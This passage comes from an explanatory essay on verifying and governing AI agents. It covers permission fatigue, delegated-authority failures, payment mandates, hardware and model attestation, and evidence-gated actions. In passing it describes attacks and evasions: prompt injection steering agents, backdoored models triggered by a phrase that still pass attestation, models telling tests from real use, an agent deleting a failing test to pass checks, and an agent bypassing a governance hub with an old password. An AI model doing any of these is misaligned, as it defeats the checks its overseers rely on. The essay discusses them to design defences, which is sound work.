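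Many users turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributed 105 of them partly to weak review by users. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

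Setting rules in advance did worse than the two alternatives tested in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group judged every action separately and approved 40% of the overreaching requests. A second group, for whom a model handled the routine actions and passed on the rest, approved 46%. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then approved 67% of the overreaching requests that reached them.

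The rules did little because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140, which left those decisions for later. It is less clear why they then approved so much. They may have trusted requests more after setting rules, or the groups may have differed, since Yan recruited part of this one separately. Some approvals were sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Without that action, the three approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains.

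People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of these rejections probably reflect taste rather than caution, but the difference is still some evidence that an agent should ask rarely, and about things its principal can judge. The homeowner can judge whether to appeal much better than whether a particular command should run.

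### When a valid permission isn't enough

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards, lists five ways in which delegated authority can fail. Applied to the tax appeal, they are:

- **Authority not properly bounded.** The homeowner wants one appeal, but her token allows the agent to change anything in her tax account.
- **Authority not properly attested.** The office has a record of the appeal and a record of her permission, but nothing links them.
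- **Authority not properly enforced.** The office checks her permission when the agent logs in on Monday but not when it files on Thursday, after she has cancelled it.
- **Authority not properly authenticated.** A thief uses the agent's stolen credentials, and the office treats a successful login as proof that the permission still applies.
- **Authority not properly interpreted.** She asks the agent to get her tax reduced, and it applies for a hardship discount that she never wanted.

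Better technology can do much about the first four, although no list of permitted actions can anticipate everything. The homeowner's agent might need to upload a photograph of a damp wall, which she never mentioned. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend refusing any action that isn't on the list, recording the attempt, and letting an administrator decide whether to add it. They have built such a system but report no measurements of how well it works. A company may be able to keep its list up to date this way. The homeowner, however, would have to consider each refused action herself, and she may end up allowing everything.

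A permitted action can also be wrong in context. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds up to a set amount. A refund below the limit may still need a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or the company may have suspended refunds for the season. The paper's framework, AgentBound, checks three sources before the agent acts: the delegated permission, a set of rules signed by the agent's owner, and a description from the website of what the action will do and whether it can be undone. It then applies the strictest result. A manager can approve a refund that needs review, but that approval can't raise the agent's limit.

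AgentBound can express more of what the owner wants than a spending cap can, but the owner has to anticipate the relevant circumstances and write rules for them. Kaul and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from the threats AgentBound is designed to stop. If a customer invents a convincing story about a broken kettle and every rule permits the refund, the agent will issue it.

Several steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. An agent might have permission to read confidential files and to send email, but not to email the files to outsiders. Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden combinations and blocks the step that would complete one. This works only if the list is complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate of data theft on one benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%. The system's memory also covers only one session, so an agent could read a file in one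 session and send it in the next. A longer memory would catch this, but it would also block more legitimate work, since many people who read confidential files have a good reason to send email later.

Authority can also go out of date, as it did when the homeowner sold her house and the agent appealed anyway. The Decentralized Identity Foundation calls this *ghost execution*. To prevent it, the tax office could check with the land registry who owns the house before accepting the appeal. For many purposes no such register exists, so the best available substitute is an expiry date on the token. A short lifetime limits the damage but interrupts long tasks, and renewing the token doesn't show that anyone still wants the work done.

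Revocation normally relies on the principal to notice that something has changed. The Foundation points out that she may be unable to if, for example, she is in hospital or has dementia. It proposes that people specify in advance what their agents should do then and who should take over, much as they do with a power of attorney. But it does not say who would decide that she is no longer capable. Software that tried to infer this from her behaviour could take control away from someone who was merely on holiday.

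### Signed payment mandates

Payments suit bounded permissions because amounts and recipients are easy to specify. A *payment mandate* is a signed purchase authorisation that a shop, bank or payment company can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has two kinds. A shopper who is present for the purchase signs a *cart mandate*, which covers particular items at a particular price. If she wants the agent to buy something later in her absence, she signs an *intent mandate* with conditions, such as running shoes for under 100 euros by Friday. Mastercard has a related proposal called Verifiable Intent.

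For the tax appeal, the homeowner could sign a mandate for a single payment of up to 50 euros to the tax office. An attacker who hijacked the agent couldn't redirect the money, because the payment company would reject any other recipient. Copying the agent wouldn't allow a second payment either, as long as the company marks the mandate as used after the first.

The signature has to cover the transaction as well as the permission. The Decentralized Identity Foundation describes a system that signed the two separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. The system's designers fixed this by signing both together.

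An intent mandate protects the user less than a cart mandate because it leaves more decisions to the agent. If a user authorizes an agent to buy shoes for up to 100 euros, a dishonest shop could use prompt injection to sell it a terrible pair for 99 euros, and the purchase would satisfy every condition of the mandate. The mandate does limit the user's loss to 100 euros, which is far better than giving the agent a card number.

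### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah combines a narrow permission with supervision that loosens over time. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The state already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and a physician's role changes in stages:

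| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The fixed list rules out actions that nobody anticipated. However badly the system malfunctions, it can't prescribe an opioid. It can still choose the wrong cream for someone with an allergy, much as the customer-service agent can issue the wrong refund. The physician is there partly to catch such mistakes. Keeping the approval stage short may also reduce fatigue, since the testers in Anthropic's study became much worse at spotting dangerous commands after 50 requests.

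A hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. A system that made a serious error with 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients without a serious error, the same reasoning rules out only rates above about 0.6%. Those figures hold only if the system stays the same, so there would be a strong case for restarting the count if Nolla replaced the underlying model.

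## Attesting the agent

If Nolla replaces the model behind its acne prescriptions, Utah can restart the count of supervised patients only if it finds out. A new model might write prescriptions much like the old one's, so the state would have to take the company's word or ask for evidence. The fourth premise of the case is that counterparties can check claims about an agent, as well as the facts the agent puts forward. Claims about the agent tend to get harder to support as they get more useful:

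| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| This hardware is genuine | The manufacturer's certificate for a key inside the chip |
| This code is running | A fingerprint of the code, signed by the chip |
| This model and these safeguards are loaded | A fingerprint that covers them too, or a mathematical proof |
| This system passed a test | A tester's signed certificate for one version |
| This system will behave | Only inference from the other four |

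The tax office cares most about the last claim, but the technology works best for the first two.

### Attesters, verifiers and relying parties

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, provide a vocabulary for this kind of checking. The IETF published the document for information and not as a formal standard, but the vocabulary fits any kind of chip or claim. It has three main roles:

- The *attester* is the system under examination. It produces *evidence*, a set of claims about its own hardware, software or settings.
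- The *verifier* judges the evidence and signs an *attestation result*.
- The *relying party* uses the result to decide what to allow.

The verifier relies on two other parties. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the hardware can report on itself reliably. A *reference value provider* publishes the values that good evidence should contain.

In the homeowner's appeal, the operator's server would be the attester and the tax office would be the relying party. A security company could act as verifier, using an endorsement from the chip's manufacturer and reference values from the software's developer. RFC 9334 uses "attester" only for the system that reports on itself. In the broader sense, anyone who signs a checkable claim is an attester, including the verifier or an auditor.

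Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the *passport model*, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any office it deals with. In the *background-check model*, the server gives its evidence to the tax office, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model suits small offices, which only need to read a result in a standard format. It also keeps the verifier from learning which offices the agent deals with, but a result may be out of date by the time an office sees it. Background checks are more current, but they show the office the raw evidence. Birkholz and colleagues warn that this evidence can help attackers by revealing that a machine runs software with a known weakness.

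### Hardware attestation step by step

Many modern processors can run a program inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter. The processor can also report what it is running there. For the homeowner's agent, the process could go like this:

1. **Manufacture.** The chip's maker puts a private key inside the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
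2. **Measurement.** When the operator loads the agent's software, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it, called a *measurement*. Changing one line of the code changes the fingerprint.
3. **Challenge.** The tax office sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. **Signature.** The chip signs the measurement together with the random number.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the measurement with the value published for that version of the software. If the code is open, anyone can compute this value independently.

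The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report. It shows that the chip signed the report after the office asked for it, but the measurement itself may date from when the software started, perhaps weeks earlier. If an attacker has since taken over the running program through a bug, the measurement will still match.

A computer starts in stages, so a reliable measurement may need a chain in which each stage measures the next. In an example from RFC 9334, permanent code in the machine measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system before starting it. The chain could continue up to the agent. If an attacker controls an early stage, the verifier can't rely on any later measurement.

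According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a match with the list of approved values is evidence that the remote system started with the approved software in a genuine protected environment. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the manufacturer built the environment, whether the list is current, and how far the verifier trusts the manufacturer.

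A match doesn't show that the approved software is any good, or that this particular machine has any right to file an appeal. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar point about a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. The company wants to admit its own laptops, not every healthy laptop of the same make.

The operator could also use one compliant machine to answer the office's challenges and a different machine to file the appeals. To prevent this, the signed report must include a fingerprint of the appeal, so that the report is valid only for that appeal.

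### A safeguard that provably ran

A *guardrail* is software that checks an agent's inputs and outputs and blocks any that break its rules. An operator can easily claim to use one and then switch it off to save money. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users check whether the guardrail is in use.

An open-source guardrail runs inside a protected environment on Amazon's cloud, in a wrapper program that all the agent's messages pass through. The hardware measures the wrapper and the guardrail. The developer then loads the agent, which stays private and unmeasured. For each reply, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement and a fingerprint of the user's message and the reply. The user can check the report without seeing the agent's code.

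Jin and colleagues tried altering the guardrail's code, the signed report and the reply, and the checks caught the change in all 210 attempts. Running inside the protected environment made replies and guardrail checks about 34% slower on average. Signing added a tenth of a second, and checking the signature took the user about 5 milliseconds. The developer also needed a larger machine, which cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent, or roughly $140 a month instead of $8. A business could easily afford that, but a hobbyist might not.

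However, one of the guardrails they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content. A user could have perfect proof that the guardrail ran and still receive a reply it should have blocked. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against a copy until the agent's bad replies get through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends.

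The proof also doesn't cover the model, because the agent used GPT-5.1 through an external service. The measured program can confirm that it contacted the genuine service, but it can't inspect the model's weights. To attest the weights too, the provider would have to run the model in protected hardware or prove mathematically that those weights produced the output.

### Proving which model produced a reply

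Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a user who sends a question to a model can't tell whether the reply came from that model or from a cheaper one that a routing service secretly substituted. A proof of execution can show which model produced the reply, without special hardware. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that binds it to one set of model weights, and then attaches to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, like the one in a personhood credential, it reveals nothing about the weights.

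It may seem that the only way to check a huge calculation is to repeat it. But a method from the 1970s, due to the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, shows how a random test can be much cheaper. A language model's work consists largely of multiplying *matrices*, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a server claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. Instead, the client picks a random column of numbers r and checks whether

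A × (B × r) = C × r.

This takes about 3n² steps, because multiplying a matrix by a single column takes n². With n = 5,000, that is 75 million steps instead of 125 billion. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as the client draws r from a large enough range after the server has fixed C. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random tests, which work even if the client has the commitment but not the weights.

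Most of the work falls to the provider, and the client does little. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a prover for open models and compares it with zkLLM, from 2024, and FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
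| Text processed | 2,048 tokens | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time on one graphics processor | 803 seconds | 223 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The three systems used different processors and prove different things, so their times are only roughly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof checks just one token (a word or part of a word), the model's most likely next one, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

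Generating a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as generating it with a faster standard program. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Proving 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. If the homeowner's agent used 100,000 tokens to prepare her appeal, proving them all would add about $1.60. She might pay that once to protect a 300-euro saving, but a provider couldn't add the cost of a proof to every reply at today's prices.

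Sable also proves the output of a slightly altered version of the model. Ordinary AI software rounds decimal numbers, and the results can depend on the order it adds them in. A proof needs one exact answer, so Solberg converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the loss may be tolerable. But the provider has to serve the converted model to everyone who wants a proof. Sable isn't suitable for secret models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights.

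Partial checks are much faster than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. This kind of check is good at catching a provider that swaps in a different model, because most of the values would be wrong, but it is less likely to catch a small change in one place.

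Even a complete proof covers only the step from prompt to reply. The harness might have altered the prompt beforehand or ignored the reply afterwards, so showing what the agent did requires signed evidence of the action itself.

### Why the right software can still do the wrong thing

The main objection to attesting agents is that proving what is running doesn't prove how it will act. *AI Identity* argues that protected hardware faithfully runs whatever code it receives and can't establish that the agent's purpose is legitimate. Improving the hardware or the mathematics won't remove this objection, because it doesn't depend on a flaw in either.

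An expert can read the code of a simple program, such as a tax calculator, and work out what it will do with any income. Nobody can read a language model's billions of weights this way, so two people can agree on exactly which model is running and still disagree about how it will respond to a new question.

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads after the measurement. If a prompt injection on a property website gets the homeowner's agent to put false prices in the appeal, every fingerprint will still match, and a proof of execution will correctly show that the approved model wrote them.

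A malicious developer could exploit this gap by training a model to behave well except when its input contains a particular phrase, then publishing its fingerprint and running the model on genuine hardware. Every check would succeed, because the model and hardware are what the developer claims they are.

Researchers have long tried to attest more than the identity of code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) traces this work from proposals for attesting a program's higher-level properties to proposals for examining the program while it runs. The paper's own system, AEGIS, is for agents on supercomputers. It attests whether the actions it has observed satisfy rules derived from the job the agent is permitted to do, and it looks for suspicious patterns across agents on the same cluster. This is closer to what a counterparty wants to know, but AEGIS covers only past actions and can detect a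 violation only if someone has written a rule against it.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

If nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its weights, the natural alternative is to test it. Suppose an independent laboratory gives the homeowner's agent 3,000 practice appeals and the agent handles every one correctly. The laboratory signs a certificate containing the result and the software's fingerprint, so the tax office can confirm that the version now running is the one that passed. Jin and colleagues cite a similar approach, called attestable audits, which proves that the model a user is dealing with has passed a security audit.

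The calculation is the same as for Nolla's patients. An agent that fails once in a thousand appeals would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so if an agent passes them all, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%.

That is good evidence for one homeowner, but a popular agent might take a million actions a day, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures. The laboratory would need about 3 million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. This might be feasible where software can grade the answers, but not where a lawyer has to read each one.

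The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the laboratory wrote 30 basic appeals and made 100 versions of each by changing the names and addresses, the agent might handle all versions of an appeal the same way. If it always did, the 3,000 tests would provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%.

A more serious problem is that the tests may not resemble real use. Reid and colleagues note that language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording and can lose track of a task as the text gets longer. An agent that passes a test of 3,000 short, tidy appeals might still fail when a homeowner uploads ten years of letters. Tests of a single agent can also miss failures that arise only when it deals with other organisations' agents. If a model can distinguish tests from real cases, its test results may not predict how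 it behaves in real use.

Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. An agent that fails on only one in a million ordinary web pages could still be easy to exploit, because an attacker who finds a page that works can show it to the agent every time. Assessing this risk requires knowing how hard and how recently skilled people have tried to break the system, since new attacks keep appearing.

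Finally, a certificate can mislead if it reports only some of the tests that were run. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of a clean run. If its developer repeats the test 20 times with fresh cases, the chance of at least one clean run is about 64%, and the developer could publish that run and discard the others. A laboratory can prevent this by announcing the test in advance and reporting every attempt.

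### Trusting the attester

An attestation is only as reliable as its signer, which is a problem when operators vouch for themselves. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company sells software for controlling agents, argue that customers should be able to check the company's signed records with tools it doesn't run. They acknowledge that an operator who controls both the database and the signing key could rewrite the records and sign them again, and that only someone with an earlier copy could detect the change.

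Outside certifiers have a different conflict of interest, because a developer that pays for its own certificate can switch to a more lenient certifier next time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning certifiers at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their tests. Some bills and standards already provide for outside certification of AI systems, and their value will depend heavily on how certifiers are chosen, paid and checked.

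Hardware attestation removes some human discretion but depends on secret keys. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains a chip's attestation key can forge evidence. The risk begins in the factory, where some manufacturers generate the key outside the chip and copy it in. Verifiers can stop accepting a single chip if its key is stolen, but if someone steals the manufacturer's own signing key, verifiers may have to stop accepting every chip the manufacturer has certified.

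In 2025, several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server can break the protections of widely used chips. This matters for agents because the operator is often the party the tax office wants to check, and an operator who owns the server has physical access to it. Hardware attestation is therefore more convincing when a separate company houses the machine. An operator who rents a server from Amazon would need to break into a data centre or find an accomplice there to get that access. The tax office still has to trust Amazon, but it may find that easier than trusting an operator it has never heard of.

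### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

All these methods assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key or find two programs with the same fingerprint. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption and signature methods that keep internet traffic secure. Both discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing any one program would not remove them. The companies informed the US government and are withholding their methods.

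The statement describes no immediate threat to the public, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reads it as a strong sign that no sudden collapse is coming. The findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

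Because the companies named no algorithms, the designers of an attestation scheme can't tell whether theirs is affected. They also can't be sure that a newer algorithm will stay secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK, so the attack did no harm, but it came from the same kind of AI-assisted research.

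The safest response is to build schemes that can change algorithms. Each attestation should name the algorithm that produced its signature, and verifiers should be able to add new algorithms and withdraw old ones. Withdrawal is essential because a forger will use the weakest algorithm that anyone still accepts. During a transition, an attester can sign each attestation with two unrelated algorithms, so that a forger has to break both.

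Evidence that must last for years needs more care. If the tenant whose bank details the agent published sues three years later, a court may have to rely on a signature that anyone can forge by then. The holder of the record could protect it by having a third party sign and date it with a newer algorithm before the old one fails. Chips could be harder to update than software, and if a manufacturer has built the algorithm or the key permanently into the hardware, the operator may have to replace the machine.

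### What narrow claims are good for

Attestation can be useful even though it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, which is the main objection to it. When a faulty model version is recalled, for example, an office that receives attested fingerprints can turn away agents running that version and keep serving everyone else. Without the fingerprints, it would have to rely on operators' descriptions of their own software, including those from operators who haven't bothered to update.

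Attestation also lets people apply what they have learned about one copy of a system to another. A laboratory's 3,000 tests are of little use to the tax office if the operator can pass them with one model and then serve customers with a cheaper one. If Nolla's server attached an attested fingerprint to each prescription, Utah could see when the software changed, without first knowing whether the new version was better or worse.

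The other reply is that combining several kinds of evidence makes lying harder. To pass off an untested agent as a certified one, an operator might have to extract a key from a chip, corrupt a laboratory and avoid being caught by occasional repeat tests. If three independent checks each catch half of all dishonest operators, only one dishonest operator in eight gets past all three. But the checks are often less independent than they look. If the chip's report, the laboratory's certificate and the repeat test results all reach the tax office through software that the operator controls, the operator may be able to defeat them together.

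How much evidence is worth collecting depends on what the counterparty could lose. For most property-tax appeals, the office would do better to check the house prices against the land registry than to ask which model compiled them. But when an agent prescribes medicine or moves large sums, a mistake may be hard to detect or undo, so even an expensive proof could be worthwhile if it catches a single change of model.

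## Attesting the action

When the tax office checks an appeal's house prices against the land registry, it checks the act rather than the agent. Some researchers want to govern all important agent actions this way. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) argues that institutions should demand independent evidence before a consequential act and leave the agent's reasoning alone. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) starts from a similar worry, that an agent with valid credentials can still issue a well-formed but unsafe command.

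### Evidence before action

Salfeld-Nebgen's main precedent is the prescription of controlled drugs. To prescribe them, an American doctor needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions with other drugs, and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Each piece of evidence comes from a different source, which can provide it without examining how the doctor reached the decision.

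Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company applied the same principle to its own software as of May 2024. At least one other engineer has to approve most code. An isolated system then builds the program and signs a certificate of what went into it, and an automatic check stops the program from starting if it breaks the service's policy. The check applies even to employees with permission to deploy, so it works the same way whether an engineer is malicious, has lost control of an account or received access by accident. Google runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on this system, which is good evidence that the approach is practical at scale, but the company gives no figures for how much harm it has prevented.

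Motive matters more in the prescription precedent than Salfeld-Nebgen suggests. Under *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a US regulation in the eCFR, a controlled-drug prescription is valid only if the doctor issued it for a legitimate medical purpose. The pharmacist shares this responsibility, and anyone who knowingly fills an improper prescription also faces penalties. The doctor's registration is also a fact about the doctor, so the precedent involves checking the actor as well as the act.

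### How the model works

In Salfeld-Nebgen's model, an agent can plan however it likes but has no credentials for designated high-risk acts. To perform one, it has to collect evidence:

1. **Intent.** The agent tells a *governance hub* what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the facts it needs.
2. **Evidence.** The agent contacts an independent source for each fact. The source checks the fact and signs an attestation that contains it, along with the source's name, the request's identifier and an expiry time.
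3. **Verification.** The hub checks that each signature is valid, that each attestation carries the right identifier and hasn't expired, and that none is missing.
4. **Decision.** The hub applies a fixed rule to the facts. The same facts always give the same answer, and the default is to deny.
5. **Action.** If the rule permits the act, the hub either performs it or gives the agent a signed token for that act alone.
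6. **Record.** The hub adds the decision and its evidence to a tamper-evident log, so that an outsider can check the signatures and apply the rule again.

Neither the agent nor the hub can forge an attestation, because only the sources hold the signing keys. A completed act also produces a signed receipt, and the rule for a later act can require that receipt. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, a patient who has transferred from another provider can't get a prescription until a receipt shows that the release of her medical records went through the same process.

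### Releasing a new feature

Suppose a coding agent has finished a new feature and wants to release it to customers. It needs attestations from a testing system, a code-review system and a security scanner. The rule permits the release only if:

- the code passed its tests, and the tests ran at least 80% of it
- at least two reviewers approved it, and none of their comments remain unresolved
- the scanner found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

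In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the tests passed and ran 94.2% of the code, and the attestation expires at 12:05. Different checks stop different kinds of bad evidence:

| What the agent submits | What stops it |
|---|---|
| A test result that someone has altered from 74% to 94% | Signature check |
| A genuine test result from last week's release | Identifier check |
| This release's test result, but at 12:06 | Expiry check |
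| Test and review results without a security scan | Completeness check |
| Three valid attestations, but only one approval | The rule |

The example attestation ties the test result to the request but includes no fingerprint of the code, so an agent could have one version tested and then release another. To prevent this, the hub would have to record the code's fingerprint at the start, and every source would have to sign the same fingerprint. Google's build certificates already include fingerprints of the finished program. Google Cloud offers customers a similar service, in which the build, the scan and the quality check each produce a signed attestation and a failed check blocks the release.

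### Evidence that the model works

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a design and a proof of concept, but no measurements or field trial. The proof of concept shows that the parts can work together, but it doesn't show how much harm they would prevent in a real company or hospital.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) reports the nearest test, which is of a related system. The system sits between agents and their tools, compares evidence such as an approved change ticket with fixed rules, and then allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person. In 60,000 synthetic cases, some with outdated or forged evidence, it made the right decision 98.9% of the time and never wrongly allowed an action. Without the evidence requirement, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of the cases. But the answer key used the same principles as the system, so the test mainly confirms that the software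 follows its rules.

The system did less well against human judgement. Two people independently assessed 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, and agreed on every one. They would have allowed 80 of the actions immediately, but the system sent 30 of those to a person for review. A language model, Gemma 4, matched the human decisions in 97.3% of the scenarios, compared with 80% for the system, and neither allowed anything it shouldn't have. The researchers didn't test Gemma on the synthetic attacks, where a fixed rule has the advantage that it can't be swayed by persuasion. Still, unnecessary reviews take up reviewers' time and add to approval fatigue.

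### When a source signs a falsehood

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a source may sign something false, and treats reliable, independent sources as a basic assumption of the model. Using several sources stops any one of them from controlling the whole decision, but the sources don't check one another, because each attests a different fact. If the scanner misses a vulnerability, the testing system can't be expected to catch it, so an organisation that wants protection against a bad scan needs a second scanner. If three sources were each independently wrong 1% of the time, at least one would be wrong in about 3% of requests (1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03).

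A source can also be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's validation program was written for software that supplied 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The update passed validation, and the computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing input. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they accepted any value for that input. No AI agent was involved, but an attestation from the validator would have been genuine but wrong. One of CrowdStrike's remedies was to release updates in stages, which limits the damage even when every check has failed. Staged release would therefore be a useful addition to Salfeld-Nebgen's model.

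The agent may also be able to influence the evidence. If a coding agent deletes a failing test, the testing system can truthfully sign that all tests passed. The 80% threshold offers little protection, since a test can run code without checking the result. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends evaluating AI-written code with tests that the agent neither wrote nor modified. This seems essential, because otherwise the agent partly controls how its own work is evaluated.

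### Facts that change before the act

If researchers announce a new vulnerability at 12:02 and the agent's scan result is valid until 12:05, the hub could still permit the release. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes short expiry times and, for facts that can change abruptly, another check immediately before acting. These measures shorten the time during which the hub could rely on an outdated result, but don't eliminate it.

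*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows how to close the gap in some cases. In its example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and waits for approval. In the meantime, the limit might fall, or another worker might issue the refund. The system rechecks only the conditions that a change affects. A new limit of £90 makes no difference, but a limit of £50 blocks the refund. The order database then makes the refund only if the order hasn't changed since the last check, so two workers can't both refund it.

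That final safeguard covers only data in the order database. If the refund limit is stored in another system, it could change just after the check. Evidence from independent organisations will often have this problem, because no single database holds all the facts. Later checks can help if the act is reversible, but they can't undo a dose of medicine that a patient has already taken. Google runs such checks at least once a day, comparing running programs with current policies and alerting their owners to violations.

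### A harmful plan in permitted steps

An agent could deliberately leak customers' addresses by releasing one feature that writes them to a log and another that lets outsiders download the log. Each feature might pass its tests and look harmless to its reviewers. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the model wouldn't prevent this, but says that human institutions have the same weakness and that people could review unusual patterns.

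This reply underestimates the institutions. A pharmacist who receives a fiftieth opioid prescription from the same doctor in one day has a legal reason to ask questions, even if the paperwork is perfect. The hub would react only if someone had written a rule about the number of prescriptions. Salfeld-Nebgen's example rule for prescribing covers the patient's age, drug interactions and the licence, but not whether the patient has a condition that the drug treats.

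The model provides some of what a reviewer would need. The log records each agent's earlier acts, and a rule can take the receipts for those acts into account. An organisation could therefore forbid certain combinations of acts, as Muruaga's system does, but only those it had anticipated.

### Deciding what to cover

Salfeld-Nebgen leaves each organisation to decide which actions need evidence, and considers this the main open problem. A sensible default limits the harm if an organisation overlooks an action. The system by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues sends any unfamiliar action to a person, and without that default it wrongly allowed 12.8% of the synthetic cases. Google bases its requirements mainly on the data a program can reach, and may apply looser ones to programs without access to sensitive data. This is probably easier than listing every dangerous action, because a company is more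 likely to know where its sensitive data is than what an agent might try to do with it.

The hub also has to be the only way to perform the act. If an agent finds an old password for the company's servers, it can release its code without asking the hub, and the hub's log will have no record of the release. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that making a record tamper-evident doesn't establish that it is complete.

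Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that collecting evidence may be too burdensome for routine acts. The decision can be fast, and took about 10 milliseconds on average in one test by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues. Waiting for the evidence usually takes much longer, since a large set of tests may run for hours and a human reviewer may be unavailable. This delay is tolerable for a new feature, but not when customers can't use the service and an engineer has a fix ready. In an emergency, Google lets developers bypass the check if they give a written justification, and it notifies the security team. A hub that denies by default needs a similar exception and equally close scrutiny of anyone who uses it.

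### The distributed legal infrastructure proposal

A much broader proposal, from March 2026, focuses on the agent. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, want to build lasting institutions around agents, with five parts:

- **Identity.** Each agent has a "soulbound" identity, which nobody can transfer to another agent. This is meant to stop an agent from shedding its bad record by starting again under a new name.
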